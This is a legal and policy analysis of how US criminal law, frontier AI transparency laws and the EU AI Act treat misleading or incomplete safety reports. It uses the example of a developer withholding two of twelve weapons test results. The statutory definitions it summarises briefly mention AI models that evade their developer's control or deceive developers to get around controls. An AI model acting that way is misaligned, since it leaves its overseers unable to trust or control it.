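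Prosecutors also argued that anyone who speaks to seek government action or answer questions must disclose all the relevant facts. That rule would have made almost every knowing half-truth to an agency a crime. The judges replied that lawyers commonly advise clients to answer truthfully without volunteering anything, and that the law does not force people to choose "between saying everything and saying nothing".

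Even breaching a specific duty to disclose may not be enough for a conviction. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict for any knowing omission designed to deceive. The D.C. Circuit said the defendant must conceal the fact by a trick, scheme or device, though it did not need to decide whether the judge's error mattered. Renaming two failed tests as "calibration runs" so that nobody counts them is probably a scheme, but leaving a box blank arguably is not.

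The lawyers Nitz and Damrau recount that prosecutors brought a new indictment after the ruling and a second jury convicted Safavian. But other courts have adopted the ruling's standard. Nitz and Damrau cite *United States v. White Eagle*, in which the Ninth Circuit reversed a similar conviction of a government employee who had failed to disclose a fraud.

An agency can create a duty to disclose by asking for specific information. In 2013, Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, corresponded with the Justice Department about whether his law firm had to register as an agent of Ukraine. Prosecutors later charged him with concealing facts. He relied on Safavian's case in asking the U.S. District Court in Washington to dismiss the charge, but the court refused. It found that Craig knew which facts mattered because the statute and the registration form set them out and officials had told him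 what they needed to know. A jury acquitted him, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Orrick's *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) advised companies that make voluntary disclosures to agencies to check them for missing information in light of Craig's case. The advice is prudent for any company that volunteers information, as AI developers often do, but a company that has not been asked for information is in a much stronger position than Craig was. The Justice Department's archived *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*, part of a manual for prosecutors, treats half-truths as covered by section 1001 only "if there is a duty to speak the truth".

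Drug law gives prosecutors a stronger basis for charging a company over its silence than nuclear law does, because the FDA lists facts that must be reported. A sponsor that knowingly hides an abandoned trial or the death of a patient on placebo has withheld an item on that list. The NRC requires licensees to be complete "in all material respects", but does not name the facts. Prosecutors could argue that a geologist in the industry knows that a fault under a reactor is material. The defence would say that a general instruction to be complete gives no better warning than a general instruction to be honest. An official can avoid this argument by writing to the company and asking for every geological report it has commissioned.

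### True answers and misleading ones

Many companies mislead regulators with true statements rather than silence. The classic case on literal truth comes from perjury law. A creditor's lawyer questioned Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy, under oath. When the lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, Bronston said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and had paid in and drawn out more than $180,000.

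The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bronston's perjury conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The justices held that a witness commits perjury only by stating something he does not believe, not by giving a true answer that implies something false. They thought the lawyer should have noticed the unresponsive answer and asked the question again. They also feared that witnesses would be less willing to testify if jurors could convict them for intending to mislead.

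In a footnote relevant to selective reporting, the justices discussed the trial judge's example of a customer who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. They doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. An AI developer that ran twelve tests and answered "ten" when an official asked for the number would be lying in the same way.

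The other footnote contrasts testimony with fraud. A lawyer decides what a witness has to talk about, whereas a swindler chooses his own facts, so the law is harsher on someone who creates a false impression through "a selection of literally true representations". Like the swindler, a company applying for a licence chooses which facts to present, and the reviewer may not know what to ask. The main reason for reversing Bronston's conviction is therefore weak for written applications, although the D.C. Circuit treats literal truth as a complete defence under section 1001 too.

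The Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) concerned a borrower who mentioned only part of his debt. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000, $20,000 and $89,000 from a bank that later failed. After receiving an invoice for about $269,000, including interest, he told the debt collector that he had borrowed $110,000 and disputed the balance. Prosecutors charged him under section 1014, which makes it a crime to lie to banks and certain agencies, even about something immaterial. The lower courts upheld his conviction without deciding whether he had said anything false, because they thought a misleading statement was enough.

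The justices unanimously disagreed. Section 1014 contains the word "false" but not "misleading", while many other statutes contain both. One example discussed at the hearing was a surgeon who tells a patient that he has done a hundred of these operations, without adding that 99 of the patients died. His statement is misleading but not false. The Court added that a statement that omits even a material fact falls under section 1014 only if the statement itself is false.

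The decision gives limited protection, because the Court accepted that context helps to determine whether a statement is false. Thompson conceded that his words would have been false if he had been asked whether he had borrowed $269,000. Justice Samuel Alito imagined a child who has eaten all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says "I ate three". Alito considered this false, because in context she is claiming to have eaten only three. He saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and those that are merely misleading. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found Thompson's statements false, though Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the jury had already settled the matter.

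The developer's liability would therefore depend on how it submitted its ten results to the regulator. If a form requires the developer to list all weapons tests, a list of ten is false in context. If the developer sends the ten unprompted under the title "selected results", it probably has not lied.

*Thompson* does not decide what section 1001 means, but Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* suggests that the ruling could affect litigation under similar laws. Section 1001, like the statute in *Thompson*, does not contain the word "misleading", but its false-statement branch covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones. In *Escobar*, the 2016 case on claims for government money, the Supreme Court read "false or fraudulent" in the light of older fraud law, which covers some half-truths. A prosecutor could argue for the same reading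 of section 1001. A defendant could answer that Congress dealt with hidden facts in the concealment branch, and that a broad reading of "fraudulent" would let prosecutors avoid proving a scheme and a duty to disclose.

The concealment branch seems to have survived *Thompson* intact. Nine months later, in *United States v. Anthony Sabaini* (2025), the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a federal agent who had taken cash from his informant, a drug dealer, and left information off his agency's forms to protect the dealer. Casemine's commentary on the decision, *United States v. Sabaini*, reads it as confirming that concealment remains a separate offence. But Sabaini had official forms to complete and a corrupt motive, so his case gives little guidance on a company with a plausible reason for leaving something out.

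### A half-truth to investors

The securities rule in *Macquarie*, the case about the company that did not discuss a cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, expressly covers half-truths. It forbids omitting a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. Thompson's half-truth about his loans might well have broken a rule with those words.

The Supreme Court decided the two cases less than a year apart and kept close to the text in both. The part of the securities rule at issue covers an omission only if it makes a statement misleading, even if there was a duty to disclose. The concealment branch of section 1001 requires a duty to disclose but no statement. A company that files nothing about a danger it must report can therefore commit a federal crime without breaching that part of the securities rule. The justices left open whether the rule's other parts, which deal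 with schemes to defraud, cover pure omissions.

### Conspiracy, obstruction and false records

Where nobody has told a clear lie, prosecutors often turn to three other offences. The table compares them with concealment.

| Offence | Conduct | Must a proceeding be under way? | Must there be a duty to disclose? | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment (section 1001) | Hiding a material fact by a trick, scheme or device | No | Yes | 5 years, or 8 in some cases |
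| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (section 371) | Agreeing to obstruct the government's work by dishonest means, and taking a step towards it | No | Courts have differed | 5 years |
| Obstruction of proceedings (section 1505) | Corruptly impeding an agency's proceeding or a congressional inquiry | Yes | Unsettled, but the definition includes withholding information | 5 years, or 8 for terrorism |
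| Falsifying records (section 1519) | Altering, destroying, hiding or falsifying a record in order to obstruct a federal matter | No | Not for altering or destroying a record | 20 years |

Section 371 is the most flexible of these laws because the crime lies in the agreement. The Supreme Court explained in *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924) that defrauding the United States includes obstructing the government's lawful functions by "deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest", even if no money is taken. The defendants had distributed leaflets urging people to refuse the military draft, and the Court threw out the charge because they had deceived nobody. By the same reasoning, a company that openly refuses to give an agency its test results does not defraud anyone, though it may break some other law.

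If two of the developer's managers agree to send the regulator only the ten clean results so that it will not open an inquiry, prosecutors can charge them with conspiracy without finding a false sentence in the filing. They need to prove the agreement, the dishonest purpose and one step to carry it out, and an email between the managers might be enough to prove all three. A manager who deletes the other two results without telling anyone has not conspired, because there was no agreement. The company can also be liable for what its employees agree, and prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy in 2021 for deceiving the aviation regulator.

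It is less clear whether people can conspire to defraud by keeping quiet about something they had no duty to reveal. In *United States v. Murphy* (1987), the Ninth Circuit reversed a conviction over laundered cash because no law had required the defendants to disclose where the money came from. Other courts have been more willing to treat coordinated evasion of an agency as fraud. In *United States v. Coplan* (2012), the Second Circuit found merit in the objection that judges, rather than Congress, had stretched the word "defraud" this far, but it followed the Supreme Court's precedents. A prosecutor who relies on section 371 alone, without a reporting rule that applied to the defendants, therefore takes a considerable risk.

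Obstruction law has expressly covered half-truths since 1996, when Congress responded to the case of John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser. The D.C. Circuit had overturned his convictions for misleading Congress about the Iran-Contra affair, partly because it found the word "corruptly" too vague. Congress then defined the word as acting with an improper purpose, including by making misleading statements or withholding information. The D.C. Circuit noted in Safavian's case that literal truth may therefore not be a complete defence to obstruction.

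Section 1505 applies only when a proceeding is pending. Courts have generally looked for an agency that can compel evidence or decide someone's rights, so a formal investigation qualifies and a contested licensing case probably does. An office that only receives a company's annual report may have no proceeding to obstruct. The law is therefore more useful against a company that misleads officials who are already suspicious than against one that keeps them from becoming suspicious.

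Congress passed section 1519 in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditors shredded documents. It covers falsifying records in "contemplation" of a federal matter, so it can apply before any official has shown interest. It also covers papers that never leave the company. Ships, for example, must log how they dispose of oily water, and the US Coast Guard inspects the logs in port. Prosecutors have repeatedly used section 1519 against engineers and shipping companies whose logs left out illegal discharges at sea. The log is presented as a full list, so a missing entry makes it false.

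Deleting two alarming test results may be the worst way for a manager to hide them, because doing so to influence a federal matter carries up to 20 years in prison. Leaving them out of a voluntary report may be lawful. The manager runs even less risk if nobody performs the tests, because then there is no record to falsify or result to conceal.

### What the reporting duty must still supply

A specific reporting duty and the general criminal law strengthen each other. A missing report may carry only a modest civil fine, but someone who schemes to hide a fact the report must contain also risks a felony conviction. The criminal law also applies to individuals and contractors whom the reporting rule may not bind, and it protects the records that inspectors rely on.

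These laws do not, however, require a company to test its product, tell the government what it has learned, or update its earlier statements. If a separate law requires the company to report new results, hiding them may amount to concealment. Otherwise, the company can usually keep them to itself.

Criminal law also deals poorly with deliberate ignorance, although courts treat some people who avoid the truth as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that such a person must have believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A director who tells his staff not to show him results he expects to be bad, and then certifies that he knows of no bad results, could meet this standard, but a company that never runs a further test, without much idea of what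 it would find, could not.

Criminal law does not cover honest or careless omissions, so it gives a company no reason to check whether a database has dropped results. A prosecutor must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the filer knew of the omission, often in cases where each employee knew only some of the facts.

TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement data, counted only 190 convictions under section 1001 in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. The figure does not separate companies' safety filings from lies told to investigators, and it omits any false filings charged under more specific laws. Prosecutors generally charge false tax returns under the tax code, for example, according to Freeman Law's *Section 1001 False Statements*. Where the law allows, an official who suspects an omission will usually find it quicker to withhold an approval or demand the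 missing data than to seek a prosecution.

Regulators can make omissions easier to prosecute by asking more specific questions. The FDA's standard application form requires the signatory to certify that the data are, to the best of their knowledge, true and accurate, and it carries a warning that cites section 1001. The certification does not mention completeness, so a prosecutor in a case about a missing trial would have to rely on the separate duty to submit full reports. A form could require the signatory to certify that the application lists every test the company began, including unfinished ones. Anyone who knowingly certified a list of ten tests when the company had begun twelve would be making a false statement, and prosecutors would not have to establish what a true statement implied.

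## What frontier AI laws say about misleading and incomplete reports

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on the models' dangers. These laws let a developer release a model without waiting for an official to accept its evidence, unlike the rules for reactor licences and drug approvals. The three states rely mainly on what developers publish about themselves, and can fine them for missing or misleading documents. The European Commission can demand documents and fine a company for an incomplete answer.

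In California and New York, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both states' laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A developer's twelve weapons tests clearly concern such a risk. A half-truth about a lesser harm, such as a chatbot's effect on lonely users, would fall outside these laws.

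### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to produce four kinds of document:

- a frontier AI framework, published on the company's website, that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
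- a transparency report, published no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model, that summarises the risk assessments conducted under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets;
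- a report to the same office on each critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

An alarming test result does not count as a critical safety incident. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke that behavior. A bad result from testing a model's weapons capabilities therefore belongs in the transparency report, or in the quarterly summary if it concerns internal use.

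SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, this extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to official documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. It covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a developer could not use the defence available to Patrick Thompson, the borrower who truthfully mentioned only part of his debt.

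An exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the statement must meet both conditions. VEPCO would have met the first in 1973 but struggled with the second, since it had begun studying the fault under North Anna a week before denying that anyone suspected one. In effect, the exception brings the state-of-mind requirement close to negligence.

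The ban on misleading statements does not cover a pure omission, but the penalty clause may cover one indirectly. It allows the state to fine a large developer that fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document". A transparency report that leaves out the results of an assessment it should have summarised probably does not comply. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so on this reading the state could fine a developer for an incomplete report even if the omission was honest. A court might reject this strict reading, but it would have to explain why the legislature attached the exception to one duty and not the other.

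### Ways around the California rules

A developer still has several ways to keep two alarming results out of its transparency report without clearly breaking the law. The report must cover assessments conducted under the framework, and the developer writes the framework. If a research team ran the two tests out of curiosity, the developer can argue that they were not part of any assessment it had to summarise. It would then only have to avoid implying that the other ten results were the only ones it had.

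The developer also decides how detailed a summary is. The summary of a twelve-test assessment might report "no significant risk" without mentioning any individual test. If two of the tests had bad results, but the company's experts had honestly weighed them and explained them away, it would be difficult to call that conclusion misleading. A regulator reading the summary would still not learn about the bad results.

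Developers may redact what they publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They might, for example, redact details of how a model helped with a weapon. The developer must describe what it has removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and must keep the full text for five years. A redaction is better for the regulator than an omission because it shows that something is missing. But SB 53 does not give any official a specific right to see the full text, so the state would have to use its general investigative powers to get it.

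SB 53 also contains hardly any duty to update. If the developer gets the two alarming results a month after release, it need not publish them until it releases a new or substantially modified model. Even for incidents, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", but does not have to.

The quarterly summaries are stricter in one respect, because they must cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, whether or not it was part of the framework. California has exempted these summaries and the incident reports from its public records law, so a citizens' group like the one that raised the alarm about the fault at North Anna could not read them.

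Employees may be the state's best source of information about missing results. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the act. These staff will often include the person who ran the two tests.

### What California gave up in drafting

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes legislators made to address objections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections,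 which matters if an outside laboratory ran the tests. These changes either reduced liability for a misleading report or made one harder to detect.

Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. SB 53 also does not specify how to count violations. VEPCO paid for each false statement, but it is unclear whether a report that lacks two results contains one violation or two.

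*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. The statute covers what developers must do in much more detail than how the government verifies it. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but nobody has to check a transparency report against the developer's own records. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

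### How New York lost its ban on omissions

New York's legislature first chose a different rule in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. A large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents it had to produce. These included a safety protocol, which it had to publish, and reports of safety incidents, which were due within 72 hours. The developer also had to record the specific tests and results used in its assessments, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep the record until five years after the model went out of use. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also seek a court order against the developer.

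Under this version, a test record that left out the two alarming results could have breached the act even if it contained no misleading sentence. The state would have had to prove that the developer knew of the omission. The separate duty to record and keep test results carried the same fines and did not require knowledge, so the state could probably have punished a careless gap too. The ban on omissions was most useful for this record, but the developer did not have to publish its results or send them to anyone, so officials might never have seen the record.

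Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had reviewed her proposal, that it replaced the original text with a near copy of SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In January, the New York State Senate (2026) printed the resulting bill, which repeals and replaces the original article. Hochul signed it in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

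The new text repeats California's ban on materially false or misleading statements, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It contains neither "omissions" nor "knowingly". The word "omissions" most likely disappeared because Hochul replaced the whole passage with California's wording, which did not contain it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum she issued on signing the act, in which she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That complaint is general, and it is hard to tell whether anyone objected to "omissions" itself. Some legal commentary, including a summary in the National Law Review, still repeats the repealed wording.

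Removing the word weakened the act less than one might expect. Large developers must now publish summaries of their assessments and results, which the original did not require, and the state no longer has to prove that a developer knew a statement was misleading. The amended act is arguably stricter than the original for a developer that reports only ten of its twelve results.

The loss of the test record seems more serious, because an investigator may have nothing to compare with the published summary unless developers must write down every test. The amended act also drops the original's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have made it easier to show that a bad result was material, because the result would have borne directly on whether the release was lawful. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million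 for later ones. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Hochul had proposed capping them at $1 million.

New York's law improves on California's in a few places. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore cannot put off the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion, as a nuclear licensee can under the NRC's two-day rule. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the quarterly one.

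The office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its registration with the state, but the registration covers only matters such as names, addresses and owners. The office's rulemaking power is more important. It may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could probably require developers to list every catastrophic-risk test they begin. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California did not give its own agency such broad power.

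### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois largely modelled it on the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens with the same words as theirs. Illinois therefore probably treats misleading statements similarly, although New York's experience shows how much one or two words can matter.

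In Illinois, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results in their transparency reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum fines are the same as New York's.

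Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires an annual audit. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

An auditor could catch the developer that reported ten results out of twelve by comparing its internal records with its published summary, but only if the developer kept records of the two omitted tests and let the auditor see them. An audit of compliance with the developer's own framework might still find nothing wrong if the developer ran those tests outside it. A thorough auditor would ask for a list of every weapons test and then ask the staff who ran them whether the list was complete.

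In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a report on the three states, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to list the tests they run, because that requirement would not go out of date when the tests changed.

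### Incomplete answers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. These developers, which the Act calls providers, must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. If their models pose "systemic risk", they must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk.

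*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, allows the Commission to request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" ignores a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

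Because the article covers "incomplete" information, the Commission does not have to show that a partial answer created a false impression. If it asks for all of a developer's weapons evaluations and receives ten out of twelve, the answer is incomplete, whatever its title. The Commission must show at least negligence, so the rule is slightly more lenient than the NRC's near-strict liability. A developer whose database had dropped the two results might avoid liability if it had taken reasonable care. Lawyers may answer on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they supply.

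What officials learn depends largely on how they word the request. If they ask only for the evaluations described in the developer's published safety report, they may receive a complete answer that contains ten results. They would then be in the position of the lawyer who questioned Samuel Bronston about his Swiss bank accounts and failed to follow up. The AI Office can reduce this risk by first holding a "structured dialogue" with the developer to find out what testing it has done.

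It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete document that it volunteers. Article 101 mentions requests and incomplete information in the same clause, and Article 91 requires each request to warn of fines for incomplete information. This suggests that the offence concerns answers to requests, but Article 101 does not expressly limit it to them. Article 99(5), which deals with other AI systems, does have such a limit. It provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities, or to the bodies that certify products, "in reply to a request". These fines do not require intent or negligence, though authorities consider both when they set the amount. A developer could argue that Article 101 has the same limit, and the Commission could reply that the legislators would have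 written it into Article 101 if they had intended it, as they did in Article 99(5).

The Commission can also learn about dangers that a developer leaves out. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. Its own tests might then reproduce the two alarming results that the developer withheld. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and to revise the report if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine.

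### The twelve tests under each law

Unless a row indicates otherwise, the table assumes that a large frontier developer ran twelve weapons tests under its published framework on a model it was about to release. Two tests gave alarming results, and the developer knowingly left them out of its report. Illinois has no separate column because its answers are probably the same as California's.

| What the developer does | California, and New York from 2027 | New York's act as first passed | European Union |
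|---|---|---|---|
| Reports ten results and states that it ran no other tests | Breach | Breach | Breach if it was answering a request. Otherwise uncertain |
| Reports ten results as its weapons testing and does not mention the other two | Breach | Uncertain, because it did not have to publish its results | Breach if the request covered all the tests. Otherwise uncertain |
| Runs the two tests outside its framework and reports only the other ten | Uncertain. Depends on whether the report implies that there were no others | Uncertain, for the same reason as above | Breach if the request covered all the tests. Otherwise uncertain |
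| Reports nothing about weapons | Probably a breach | Probably no breach if it kept the test record | Breach if the request covered weapons tests |
| Gets the two results after release and keeps quiet | No breach, unless it repeats old claims or the tests concern internal use | Probably no breach if it kept the test record | Probably no breach until the Commission asks, if it has updated its documentation |
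| Loses the two results through carelessness | Probably a breach | Probably a breach of the duty to keep a test record, but not of the ban on omissions | Breach if it was answering a request and was negligent |
| Stops after the tenth test to avoid more bad results | No breach, unless its framework promised further tests | No breach, unless its safety protocol promised further tests | Uncertain. It may have breached its duty to evaluate the model |

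Both states prohibit false or misleading statements only if they are material, but neither defines the word. Since no official in either state decides whether a developer may release a model, a judge might ask whether the information would have mattered to the developer's customers, to the public or to an official considering an investigation. Two results showing that a model could help build a weapon would be material by any of these standards, but a slightly worrying score on a test that experts dispute might not be.

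The last row shows how the laws deal with deliberate ignorance. In the United States, the main legal constraint on a developer is its own published framework, which it must follow. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise fewer tests or to describe them in general terms. The state can fine a developer for breaking a precise promise but has much less basis for a fine if the promise was vague.

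### Voluntary submissions to federal testers

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. A 2026 executive order instead adopts a voluntary standard for frontier AI safety, as Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes. Some developers have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release.

Section 1001, the federal false-statement law, very probably covers lies told to such testers, because its requirement of federal jurisdiction is broad. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. The lower courts dismissed the charge because the FBI had no power to make binding decisions on the matter, but the Supreme Court held that an agency's jurisdiction also includes the investigations it has authority to conduct. By the same reasoning, a testing office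 does not need the power to block a model's release for the law to apply. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie was material, for example because it could have influenced which tests the office ran or whether it warned other agencies.

A developer that volunteers ten of its twelve results and says nothing about the other two has probably not made a false statement. The concealment branch requires a specific duty to disclose, which a voluntary programme does not usually create. A testing agreement might include a promise to share all weapons results, but it is uncertain whether a court would consider that enough after Safavian's case. The testers can avoid most of this difficulty by asking in writing how many weapons tests the company has run on the model.

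Section 1001 would not normally apply to a transparency report that a developer publishes under state law, or to a summary it sends to a state office, because neither is a federal matter. However, California and New York both let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own, and a developer could then comply with state law by meeting that standard. If the standard required reports to a federal agency, a knowing lie about an incident could lead to a prison sentence as well as a fine.

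### Proposals in Congress and California

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal law in June 2026 and introduced the Frontier Act in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Mondaq reported that the June draft would apply the states' approach nationally and block certain state laws on AI development for three years. Its effect on misleading reports would depend partly on whether it blocked the state bans on misleading statements. If it did, and Congress replaced them with a ban on only false statements, the *Thompson* decision suggests that courts would not treat many half-truths as violations.

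A federal law could also make omissions much riskier for developers than they are under state law. If Congress required developers to send all catastrophic-risk test results to a federal agency, a manager who schemed to hide two of them would face up to five years in prison under the concealment provision of section 1001. A general duty to be transparent would probably not be specific enough to support that charge. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law was narrower and would have made it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework.

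In November 2026 Newsom proposed strengthening California's law. His plan includes baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The oversight might restore something like the audits that legislators dropped from SB 53. The shutdown power would also affect the law on misleading statements, although it is not a reporting rule. Because officials would have to decide whether to shut down a dangerous model, the Attorney General could argue that a missing test result was material if it might have led them to do so.

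## What theory predicts about penalties for omission

Laws that punish omissions are based on the assumption that companies would otherwise keep bad results to themselves. In 1981 two economists showed that this need not happen, because buyers may treat a seller's silence as bad news, which leaves the seller no reason to stay silent. Their argument works only if buyers know that the seller has something to tell them, and a safety regulator often doesn't know whether a company has results to report.

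### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie on the label. A buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Likewise, the buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller gains nothing from a vague label, so he states the number. Grossman asked what a disclosure law could add to a ban on lying, and in this example it adds nothing.

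Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a "persuasion game", in which a salesman or regulated company chooses which facts to show a customer or regulator but cannot falsify them. Because the company can correct an impression worse than the truth by showing everything, the regulator never ends up underestimating it. A regulator who draws correct inferences also does not overestimate companies on average, so he cannot overestimate any of them. Every report must therefore reveal whatever matters to his decision.

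On this theory, the developer that ran twelve weapons tests would report all twelve even without the threat of a fine. An official who received ten results would assume the worst about the other two, so the developer would do better to report them unless they were as bad as possible.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. An official who could read only ten of the twelve results would know that the other two were no better than the worst of the ten, but not whether they were alarming.

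In both versions the official has to know that there were twelve tests. Milgrom acknowledged that he had in effect assumed the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that economists could instead assume the buyer cannot check the number of facts, but he did not explore this himself.

### When regulators cannot tell whether a company ran a test

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information. Later work built on the idea that a manager may have no information to disclose and be unable to prove it. Outsiders then cannot tell a company hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

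A hypothetical example illustrates how much protection this gives. Suppose a test gives each model a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and the regulator believes that half of all developers have run the test. Silent developers either never ran it, in which case their models would score 50 on average, or are hiding a low score. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer's model is therefore about 41. A developer whose model scored 60 will publish the result, while one whose model scored 5 will stay silent and have its model judged as about a 41.

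If the regulator believes that 90% of developers have run the test, his estimate for a silent developer falls to about 24, and if he believes that 99% have, it falls to about 9. Grossman's result returns only as the regulator becomes certain that all of them have. Evidence that a test took place therefore makes silence less attractive to the developer, even if it doesn't reveal the result. The advance copies of trial plans that the FDA receives have this effect.

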